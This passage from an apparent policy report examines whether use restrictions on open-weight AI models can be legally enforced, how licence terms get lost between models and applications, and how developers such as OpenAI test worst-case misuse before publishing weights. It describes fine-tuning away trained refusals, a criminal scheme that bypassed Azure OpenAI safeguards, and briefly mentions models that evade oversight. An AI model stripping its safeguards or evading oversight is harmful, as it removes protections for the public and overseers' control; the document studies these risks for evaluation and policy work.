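If the firm clicked to accept the terms on the developer's own page, there is a contract, but the firm can argue that federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", it. Contract law in the United States is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright.

Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Congress left facts and ideas free for anyone to use, and letting a company control them through its terms of service would defeat that purpose. The developer therefore can't avoid preemption by conceding that copyright doesn't protect its weights.

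Federal appeals courts disagree about how broadly this applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a database of telephone listings under a licence that forbade commercial use, then sold access to it online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who make it and so isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts have followed this decision.

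The Second Circuit, based in New York, has taken a different view. The website Genius publishes transcriptions of song lyrics whose copyright it doesn't own, and its terms forbid copying them. Genius sued Google for breach of contract, alleging that Google displayed its transcriptions in search results. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying. A developer suing someone for training a competing model on its model's output would face nearly the same problem.

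The ban on false stories has a better chance because the developer's complaint is about deception. Henderson and Lemley compare this to a Ninth Circuit case in which surfers sued the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch for using a photograph of them in an advertising campaign and selling shirts like the ones they wore in it. Their claim survived because the company had done much more than republish a photograph. The public relations firm likewise did more than reproduce the model's output. An old term from Midjourney, which sells image generation, would be harder to defend because the complaint behind it is about copying. Midjourney threatened to collect money from users whose infringement of others' intellectual property cost it money.

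To win on copyright, the developer must argue that the ban is closely connected to copying, yet to save the contract claim it must argue that the ban is about something else. Lawyers can plead both positions as alternatives, but evidence for one will weaken the other.

Under conflict preemption, a court may also ask whether enforcing the contract would obstruct the purposes of federal law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that had scraped and sold public posts. X did not own the posts, and its standard terms covered hundreds of millions of users. Alsup found that enforcing those terms would give X a right to exclude others from the posts, which the posts' authors had never granted. He also found that it would prevent people from relying on fair use and restrict material that copyright law leaves free to use.

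Alsup said he was not dealing with a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. A dispute described by the law firm Proskauer (2025) involves a contract closer to that kind. Fastcase licensed its legal data to the AI company Alexi, and sued after the two disagreed about whether the licence allowed Alexi to use the data in a generative AI product. A public licence on a downloadable model looks more like X's terms, because the developer writes it alone and offers it to everyone.

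Even so, Alsup accepted that copyright law should not displace state privacy law, and Henderson and Lemley think it should not displace narrow bans on deception or election interference either. They would not protect a commercial restriction disguised as an ethical one. Alsup's ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

### Misuse of copyright

The firm can also defend itself against the copyright claim by arguing copyright misuse, meaning that the developer used its copyright to control something the copyright doesn't cover. In the leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit refused to let Lasercomb enforce its software copyright because its license barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years. The Fifth Circuit applied the same doctrine in *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999) to a company that licensed its telephone switch software only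 for use with its own hardware.

A ban on smearing banks doesn't restrict competition, so StarCoder's list should be fairly safe from this defence. A licence that mixes ethical and commercial terms is more vulnerable. Examples include Llama 2's licence, which bans using the model to improve other language models, and Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The defendants in *Lasercomb* had not agreed to the 99-year ban, yet the court let them rely on it. By that reasoning, the public relations firm could use a ban on competition to defeat a copyright claim about something else.

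Misuse is not a defence to the contract claim, but judges can refuse to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law or public policy. Like misuse, these objections apply mostly to terms that restrict competition.

### What the developer lost

A party that wins a breach of contract claim normally recovers the money it lost because of the breach. In this case the bank lost depositors, but the developer lost no sales because it gave its model away. The developer could claim harm to its reputation if newspapers blamed its model for the stories, but it would have to quantify the damage and show that the firm caused it. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to establish and too small to protect the developer's interests.

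Commercial terms are much easier to enforce than ethical use restrictions. If a large company passes the revenue limit in the Kimi K3 licence without a separate agreement, Moonshot can ask for the fee it would have charged. A promise to pay is also less likely to be preempted, even in some courts that are otherwise strict about preemption.

A copyright owner can sometimes recover a sum set by statute without proving any loss, but generally only if it registered the work in time, and the Copyright Office might refuse to register model weights. The developer may therefore care more about an injunction, a court order telling the firm to stop. A firm that disobeyed the order could be punished for contempt of court, but it could comply by switching to another model and using that to write the same stories.

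The bank can sue the firm for defamation without relying on the licence. Many other forbidden uses are also illegal. Licence terms would add most where the law permits the conduct. For example, the US Constitution's protection of free speech stops legislators from banning much hate speech, but it does not stop a developer from forbidding it by contract. The developer would then find it even harder to show a financial loss, though.

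### Anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law

The developer might turn to two federal statutes that don't depend on the licence being a valid contract. One is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The firm had no lock to bypass, because the developer gave it the weights. If the firm fine-tuned away the model's trained refusals, the developer could argue that they were a lock, but refusals control what the model writes and don't block access to an existing work. The Copyright Office also concluded in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails is not circumvention under the DMCA.

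The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer without permission or exceed the access they have. Website owners used to argue that anyone who broke their terms of service had exceeded authorised access. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that he had not broken this law because he was entitled to the information, even though his purpose was improper.

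The public relations firm has an even better defence, because it ran the model on its own computers. Some legal scholars have suggested that removing a trained refusal could count as unauthorised access to the part of the model behind it. Henderson and Lemley consider this argument strained, because the developer had already handed over the whole model.

These statutes fit hosted models better, provided someone breaks in. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people, alleging they had used stolen credentials and custom software to enter its Azure OpenAI service and generate harmful content. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the suit relied on both the CFAA and the DMCA, along with trademark and racketeering law. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) later named four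 developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The stolen credentials make this case much closer to ordinary hacking than to a breach of an acceptable use policy.

### Law outside the United States

Developers outside the United States face similar doubts about copyright but different obstacles to a contract claim. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who question whether weights qualify for copyright in Canada (Sancho McCann) and the European Union (Begoña Gonzalez Otero). EU law also gives a separate right, which US law lacks, to anyone who invests substantially in assembling a database. To use it, a developer would have to show that weights are a collection of independent items, although a single weight means almost nothing alone. Section 301 does not apply in Europe, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that EU database law does not stop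 the owner of an unprotected database from limiting its use by contract. A contract claim might therefore have a better chance in Paris than in New York. The developer would still have to prove acceptance and loss under national law, and consumer law may invalidate unfair terms if the user is a private individual.

### Lawsuits against users

Henderson and Lemley reported in June 2025 that no model maker had sought damages or an injunction under its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. They considered Stable Diffusion an obvious test case. Its licences forbade many abusive uses, yet its makers had not sued the people who openly used it to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images, but did so as a public authority enforcing California law.

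Their finding no longer holds for hosted models. On July 14, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI accuses him of breaching its terms of service by using its Grok system to create child sexual abuse material (Brittain, 2026, *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*). The company wants damages and a permanent ban on his using Grok (凤凰网科技, 2026, *AI公司罕见起诉用户，马斯克xAI控告Grok使用者制作儿童不雅内容*). xAI describes its injury as legal risk and damage to its reputation, the same kind of loss that the developer in the invented case would have to prove. In August, xAI also sued an Arkansas photographer, accusing him of making sexual images from his photographs of clients who were minors (gen-ai.news, 2026, *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*).

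An earlier xAI suit was about where users can sue the company, not about a forbidden use. In January 2026 the influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexual images of her that Grok had generated. xAI sued her in Texas for breach of contract, claiming more than $75,000, because its terms required users to bring disputes there. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms didn't apply because her complaint was about images made of her, not her own use of the service. In April she asked the Texas court to dismiss the case.

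The suits against Harwood and the photographer are weak evidence that developers will use their terms to protect the public. When xAI sued a user, it was itself facing lawsuits over sexual images that Grok had produced. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that those lawsuits blame xAI rather than users. Suing a user helps the company present him as the responsible party.

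Even a victory for xAI would settle little about whether restrictions on downloaded weights can be enforced. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so xAI's claims don't depend on a copyright in weights or on terms that passed through an intermediary. No developer appears to have brought a comparable suit under an open-weight licence by December 2026.

Henderson and Lemley suggest a reason for this reluctance besides the weakness of the claims. AI companies train their models on material from websites whose terms often forbid it, so a developer who persuaded a court to enforce standard terms strictly would be helping those websites to sue it. If companies do go to court, Henderson and Lemley expect them to enforce their restrictions on competitors well before their ethical ones.

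### Compliance without a lawsuit

Open-source licences give some reason to think that terms still matter even when no court enforces them. Courts have upheld these licences, as *Jacobsen* shows, and a Munich court enforced the GPL as early as 2004, but most compliance happens without a judge. When a company leaves out a copyright notice or fails to publish its source code, somebody writes to the company, and it corrects the mistake because that is cheaper than a lawsuit.

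Businesses may comply with AI licence terms even if courts would not enforce them. One user asked for MIT or Apache terms on a BigCode-derived model because lawyers had raised concerns, although no one had threatened to sue. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that companies may obey terms to avoid litigation they would probably win, and cite research finding that people feel bound by unenforceable contracts. They also mention a news report that a prominent Google researcher resigned because he believed the company was training on ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI's terms forbade. Google denied the report's central claim.

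The GPL is easier to enforce than use restrictions on AI models. Copyright clearly protects source code that people wrote, so a letter alleging a GPL violation carries a credible threat of a lawsuit. GPL violations are also easier to find, because anyone can check whether a company has published its source code, while outsiders can't easily tell which model wrote a false story.

Terms that influence conscientious users can also discourage useful work. Llama 3.2's policy prohibited circumventing the model's safety measures, with no exception for research. This might make a university hesitate to test how easily those measures could be removed, but it would not deter someone planning to abuse the model. Henderson and Lemley also warn that researchers and officials may come to rely on protection that the terms don't provide. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires developers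 to put certain terms in their licences.

Terms are most useful to a developer that hosts its own model, because they give it a published reason for closing an account, which it can do without a court first deciding who owns the weights. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, for breaking its usage policies. In its complaint against Harwood, xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

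## What happens to the restrictions as models are passed on

People can choose to obey a licence only if they know what it forbids. Many users of open-weight models never see the developer's page because they use an application built on the model or on a fine-tuned version of it. The list of forbidden uses reaches them only if everyone in between passes it on, as flow-down clauses require.

Some use restrictions don't accompany the model when it is first released. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 106 had documentation referring to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19 per cent of the sample, but neither the models' documentation nor their licences mention it.

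### Tracing a chain from dataset to application

Someone who publishes a model on Hugging Face can list its licence, its training datasets and the model it came from in its metadata. Applications are harder to connect to models because most of their code is on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and no register records which models they use.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, reconstructed these connections. They used the metadata to link datasets to models, then searched GitHub for code containing each model's full name, such as "bigcode/starcoder". Because a name can appear in a comment, they also analysed the structure of the code to confirm that it called the model. They then ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licences, on each application. The process produced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses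 the model.

The researchers sorted licences into categories by the obligations they impose. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, require little more than keeping copyright and licence notices. OpenRAIL and Llama licences are in a category of AI-specific licences. The researchers counted a category as preserved if the next item in the chain also had a licence in that category.

In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one item had no stated licence or only a vague label such as "other", which may sometimes mean a custom licence with use restrictions. In the remaining 87,639 chains, permissive licences persisted from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time, while every category with heavier obligations did so less than 7 per cent of the time.

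Those end-to-end figures start from the dataset's licence, and it is unsettled whether a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it. The step from model to application matters more for use restrictions on models. Only 4.2 per cent of these steps kept an AI-specific licence, and 77.9 per cent ended with a permissive one.

### Why an earlier audit found even less

In a larger audit published the year before, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, the same research group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared licences across 362,424 links between models and applications. In 35.5 per cent of these links, the application's licence dropped restrictive terms that the model's licence contained. Only 0.4 per cent of applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that kind.

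The 0.4 and 4.2 per cent figures come from different samples, so the rise does not mean that compliance improved tenfold. The 2025 audit started from 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face, whether or not their developers had named any training data. The 2026 audit could include only models that declared a dataset, which 7.1 per cent of models on the site do. It also counted chains, so an application can count several times. For example, an application using the popular model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which lists 21 training datasets, could appear in up to 21 chains.

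The 35.5 per cent figure also depends heavily on which combinations of licences count as a conflict. The rate fell to 3.2 per cent when Jewitt and colleagues applied the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, and to 1.1 per cent under an earlier research project's rules. The researchers prefer their own rules because the older ones were not designed for AI-specific restrictions, which is a fair reason. But 84.9 per cent of the conflicts they found were of one type, in which a permissively licensed application used a model with an AI-specific licence. Without that type, the rate would be about 5 per cent, so most of the result depends on whether that combination really is a conflict.

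### StarCoder's 321 applications

StarCoder was released with use restrictions. The 2026 audit found 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, and seven of them carried an AI-specific licence. For the other 314, Jewitt and colleagues write, "no record of those prohibitions survives".

This goes too far, because an application's licence normally covers its own code, which the programmer may license as they like. BigCode itself released StarCoder's source code under Apache 2.0. A permissive licence on the software does not remove the restrictions on the model.

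An application can also name StarCoder without containing it, because its code may download the weights from Hugging Face to the user's computer. To get the weights, each person must first accept the licence on BigCode's *StarCoder* page by ticking a box to promise to follow the "use restrictions and sharing requirements". A user who installs such an application will therefore have been asked to agree to the terms, regardless of the application's label.

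Under BigCode's licence, only people who share or host the model have to pass on the restrictions. ScanCode's database has an entry for this licence, so the program should recognise a copy in an application's files. It would not find restrictions that a company had reworded and put in the terms of service on its website. The same result can therefore describe very different conduct:

| What the application's developer does | Has the developer met the duty to pass on the restrictions? | Likely result in the audit |
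|---|---|---|
| Publishes code that downloads StarCoder from BigCode's page | Probably has no such duty, having not shared the model | Licence dropped |
| Hosts StarCoder and puts the restrictions, with a copy of the licence, in the service's terms | Yes | Licence dropped |
| Distributes the weights with only an MIT licence | No | Licence dropped |
| Distributes the weights with BigCode's licence | Yes | Licence kept |

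The audit can't show how many of the 314 applications belong in each of the first three rows. Losing the restrictions matters most when a developer hosts the model or distributes a copy without the terms, because users then never see BigCode's checkbox.

Even in those cases, a missing licence is evidence only that users may not have been told about the restrictions, not that anyone broke them. Most people who use a coding assistant don't want to write ransomware, and someone who does could use one of the seven applications that kept the licence.

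### Relabelled models

The duty to pass on restrictions is clearer when somebody publishes a modified model, because the new weights are subject to the original licence. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licence labels of derived models with those of their parent models. The label changed in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 cases.

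Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. When people relabelled derivatives of Google's Gemma, for example, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma terms required them to give recipients a copy of Google's agreement. Such relabelling is stronger evidence of broken licence terms than an MIT label on an application, but it is not conclusive, since a publisher could choose the wrong label and still include the agreement among the model's files.

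The overall rate covers every kind of licence, so it does not measure how often use restrictions in particular disappeared. But it suggests that labels carry over from one model to another much more often than from a model to an application. TheBloke, a Hugging Face user who republished StarCoder in another file format, kept the OpenRAIL label on the copy, *starcoder-GGML*.

Other information about the models disappears too. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's documentation was on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it. The documentation for about 30 per cent of derived models contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". A restriction explained only in the original documentation could easily be lost.

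### Neglect or rejection

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and social pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Habit may explain as much as this pressure does. In the 2025 audit, 90.6 per cent of all application licences were permissive. Among applications that used permissively licensed models, the figure was 91.9 per cent, about what one would expect if programmers never looked at the model's licence. The high survival rate of permissive licences is therefore poor evidence that people take more care to respect them.

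A third audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026), supports this explanation. It examined chains in which the dataset, model and application all had one of three common permissive licences. Anyone who redistributes a work under such a licence must include the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models, compared with 8.1 per cent of the applications.

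Large organisations did no better. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. When a model had both, only 121 of 2,104 linked applications (5.75 per cent) included the notice. Some of the others may not have needed it, because they downloaded the model instead of redistributing it.

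Hardly anyone has an ethical or commercial reason to leave out the text of the MIT licence, and including it takes a minute. If publishers omit even this, they may also drop an OpenRAIL licence without objecting to its restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues think the design of GitHub and Hugging Face is partly responsible. GitHub users conventionally put a licence file beside their code, while Hugging Face users select a licence in the metadata and often don't add a file.

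### Tools for tracking licence terms

If much of the loss is due to neglect, better tools could prevent some of it. A single licence label poorly describes an application whose code is under MIT and whose model is under OpenRAIL. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, can record the two licences separately. For an application using StarCoder, it could list the code, the model and the model's training data, each with its own licence.

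Government agencies have begun to standardise such lists for AI. In May 2026, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI announced in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* that the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group had agreed on minimum contents. These include licence information, model lineage and the origin of datasets, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The agencies stress that the elements "are not mandatory", SecurityWeek reported.

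Software can generate these lists, but only from information that publishers provide. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated them for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the required structure, but many lacked AI-specific information such as a model's limitations and guidance on responsible use.

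A program also can't work out what a licence forbids from its name alone, especially when developers write their own clauses, so the terms themselves have to be machine-readable. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licences and clauses as permissions, duties and prohibitions, so that software can detect contradictions. It found a compatible licence for the application in 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications. Changing the application's licence may be the wrong remedy, though, because a programmer who wants to keep their own code under MIT could often list the model's terms separately.

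The most practical improvement would probably be for platforms to warn developers about licence conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub do this, and that they display the licences of a project's upstream components beside its own. The line of code that loads StarCoder already contains the model's name, so a checker could look up the licence and remind the programmer of its terms before publication. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms also carry information over automatically when someone publishes a derived model, and that developers cryptographically sign their documentation so that recipients can detect changes.

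None of this helps if a publisher conceals where a model came from, so researchers are trying to infer a model's ancestry from its behavior. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (November 2026) proposes one method. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it was trained on, and models later derived from it should inherit some of that increase. If model B assigns unusually high probabilities to the examples used to fine-tune model A, but A shows no such increase on the examples used to fine-tune B, then B probably descends from A. The method could expose a relabelled model if investigators can test the model and have suitable examples.

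### Use on a private machine

Even perfect records of every model's origin and licence would not show what people do with it. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance with use restrictions as "severely lacking". Code scanners can detect that a program uses a restricted model, but not whether someone is using it for a forbidden purpose. A programmer could use StarCoder to write a backup script and then ransomware without changing the application's list of components. If the model runs on the programmer's own computer, neither BigCode nor Hugging Face receives the requests or the answers.

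The output may offer some evidence if it becomes public. McDuff and colleagues suggest watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify generated material. BigCode says it has no mechanism for detecting code that StarCoder generated. Someone who controls a model's software can also usually turn off a watermark added during generation. McDuff and colleagues also propose channels for the public to report violations. These could catch a business that openly advertises a forbidden service, but are unlikely to catch someone who keeps the model and its output private.

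## How developers test whether weights are safe to publish

Developers cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model, so a developer who fears serious harm has to judge before release what the most malicious users could do with it. Developers usually name a threat, measure how much the model would help with it once its safeguards are removed, and compare that with the help people can already get elsewhere. The developer then checks the result against a threshold and decides whether to publish the weights.

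### Naming the threat

"Misuse" is too broad to test, so developers write threat scenarios that specify an attacker, the attacker's resources and the harm. In one scenario from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, small groups with little or moderate skill learn enough to carry out complex biological or chemical work. In another, well-funded experts want to produce a high-impact agent in quantity. A model that explains biology step by step may help the less skilled groups a great deal but hardly help the experts.

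Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the model developer's own. A host can try to keep some of these people from using a model, but all of them can get the weights once they are published. The researchers recommend judging an open-weight model by what the best-resourced group could get it to do, since that group can also republish its version for everyone else. They conclude that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability if its weights will be public.

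Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, is harder to fit into this scheme. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Meta considers it about equally likely under any kind of deployment, including use inside the company. Both may underestimate how much publishing weights adds to the risk, because only a host can switch off a model that turns out to evade oversight.

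### Measuring ability without safeguards

For biology, testers ask a model to answer expert questions or find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. For cyberattacks, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. In human-uplift studies, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help, which tests more directly than a quiz whether the model could help someone cause harm.

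Simple tests are more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent of the challenges in every category, Meta concludes that the cyber risk is moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back that deployment until it has tested the model on realistic networks and real software. A model that fails the simple challenges will probably also fail against a defended company, but solving them doesn't show that it would succeed against one.

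Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise earlier open-weight developers for the shortcut of reporting how often the released model refused dangerous requests, since a determined attacker would train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary testing of a model's answers gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, and that testers can get closer to the upper bound by tampering with the model. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger, which would make a good refusal rate most misleading for the largest models.

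### Marginal risk

A developer who knows what a model can do still has to estimate the marginal risk of releasing it, which is the harm the release would add beyond the harm people could already do with existing models and tools. Marginal risk equals the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate marginal risk, the harm a model would add. Analysts break an attack into parameters, such as the number of attempts and the chance of success, and estimate each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice. They then repeat the estimate with the model included. As an invented example, suppose criminals attack a certain kind of target 200 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes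 $5 million in losses. The baseline is an expected loss of $20 million a year. If a model would raise attempts to 300 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected loss rises to $45 million, so the marginal risk is $25 million a year. Loss of control has no such baseline because it can't happen without AI.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

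Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open weights in a six-step analysis that later work often cites. They tried it out on two threats:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and the attackers | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
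| 2. Assess the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
| 3. Assess existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove known images, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Fine-tuned models let non-experts depict a particular person, and real incidents had occurred |
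| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the models too, and know their own systems better | Models run on a phone or laptop, so only action against specially tuned versions and the images themselves is practical |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep investing and keep their advantage in access | Models already released will go on being misused |

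Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

The steps have held up better than some of the answers they produced. The low rating for software flaws dates from early 2024, but by July 2026 OpenAI models had exploited a previously unknown flaw during a test, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not weigh the benefits of publishing against the risk and covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

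### A baseline that creeps upward

Whether a model seems safe to publish also depends on which existing tools the developer compares it with. If developers accept each new open model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the risk can become unacceptable over many releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

Risk can accumulate when developers compare each new model only with the best open model already available. For example, a rule might permit any release that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by less than 0.1 percentage points over that baseline. If ten developers publish in turn and each model adds 0.09 points, all ten pass, but the chance rises by 0.9 points, nine times the limit for one release. If the developers had measured from the situation before the first release, the second model would have failed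 because the total increase would have reached 0.18 points.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing a new model with the previous open release as a "slippery slope", because publication cannot be undone. The problem is worse when developers use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can then rise undetected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that developers might include in their baselines the models they expect competitors to release, so that each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

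The objection shows that marginal risk shouldn't be the only rule, but the comparison is still useful. Once nine such models are on the internet, withholding the tenth avoids only the 0.09 points it would have added. A developer needs that number to know what its own decision would achieve. It also needs a fixed limit on total risk, which the 2025 safety report says companies or regulators must set before they can analyse marginal risk properly. Tse and colleagues would let the tolerable level of risk depend on society's defences, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also want developers to review periodically whether a series of releases has added too much risk in total.

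If competitors have already published models beyond a fixed limit, a developer that still keeps to it gives up the benefits of its own release and reduces the danger very little. The case for a limit that all developers share is therefore stronger than the case for restraint by any one of them.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers asked how capable the model was compared with existing ones, and how much more dangerous an attacker could make it after release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise.

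Wallace and colleagues trained versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with dangerous requests, and trained them further to be as capable as possible in biology or cyberattacks. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They did not test whether the model could improve itself, because it was far from the High level in that area. They kept the altered weights private.

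They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had placed below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might obtain by bypassing the hosted model's safeguards.

On four internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology. Its lead was often within the margin of error, except on a test of troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures,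 where it was clearly ahead. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to release.

In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and the extra training made little difference. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of professional-level challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching downloaded code in private, but so many failures would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

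The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not substantially advance it. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The weights carry the permissive Apache License 2.0, so OpenAI relied far more on its estimate of the danger than on licence terms.

The results for o3 suggest that even a maliciously trained gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's threshold, if the company had judged o3 correctly. The results for the other open models suggest that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small. The researchers gave only gpt-oss the malicious training, so they probably underestimated what the other models could do and made the marginal risk look larger than it was. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and most of the tests were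 harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared its model with a "moving target" and that no outsider oversaw the decision. SecureBio helped with the tests and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave feedback, but OpenAI made the final choice. Wallace and colleagues anticipated the first objection, writing that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, in case a series of small increases adds up to a dangerous level. Within weeks of OpenAI's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, which raised the baseline for the next developer to make such a comparison.

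### What companies promise to do at a threshold

Many companies now publish frameworks describing how they will respond to dangerous test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without stronger protection. The promised responses vary, and few frameworks have yet been publicly tested on open weights.

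| Framework | When a model crosses the threshold | What the developer then does | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025) | "High": it gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack. "Critical": it would uniquely enable one | High: withholds the model until it has reduced the risk to moderate. Critical: stops development if it cannot reduce the risk | No public assessment of the open-weight Llama 4 |
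| Meta, 2026 version | "High": deployment could substantially contribute to such an attack | Deploys only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower | Muse Spark |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "High": in biology, it gives novices meaningful help with known threats | Deploys only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged to be below High |
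| Tse and colleagues | It crosses a red line for a particular danger | Suspends release and evaluates again | Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, three months before publication of the framework |

Meta's two versions are more similar in substance than in their labels for the high risk level. Version 1.1, from February 2025, labels that level "Do not release", but Meta was also to reduce the risk to moderate and could then release the model. The April 2026 successor labels the high level "Deploy with mitigations".

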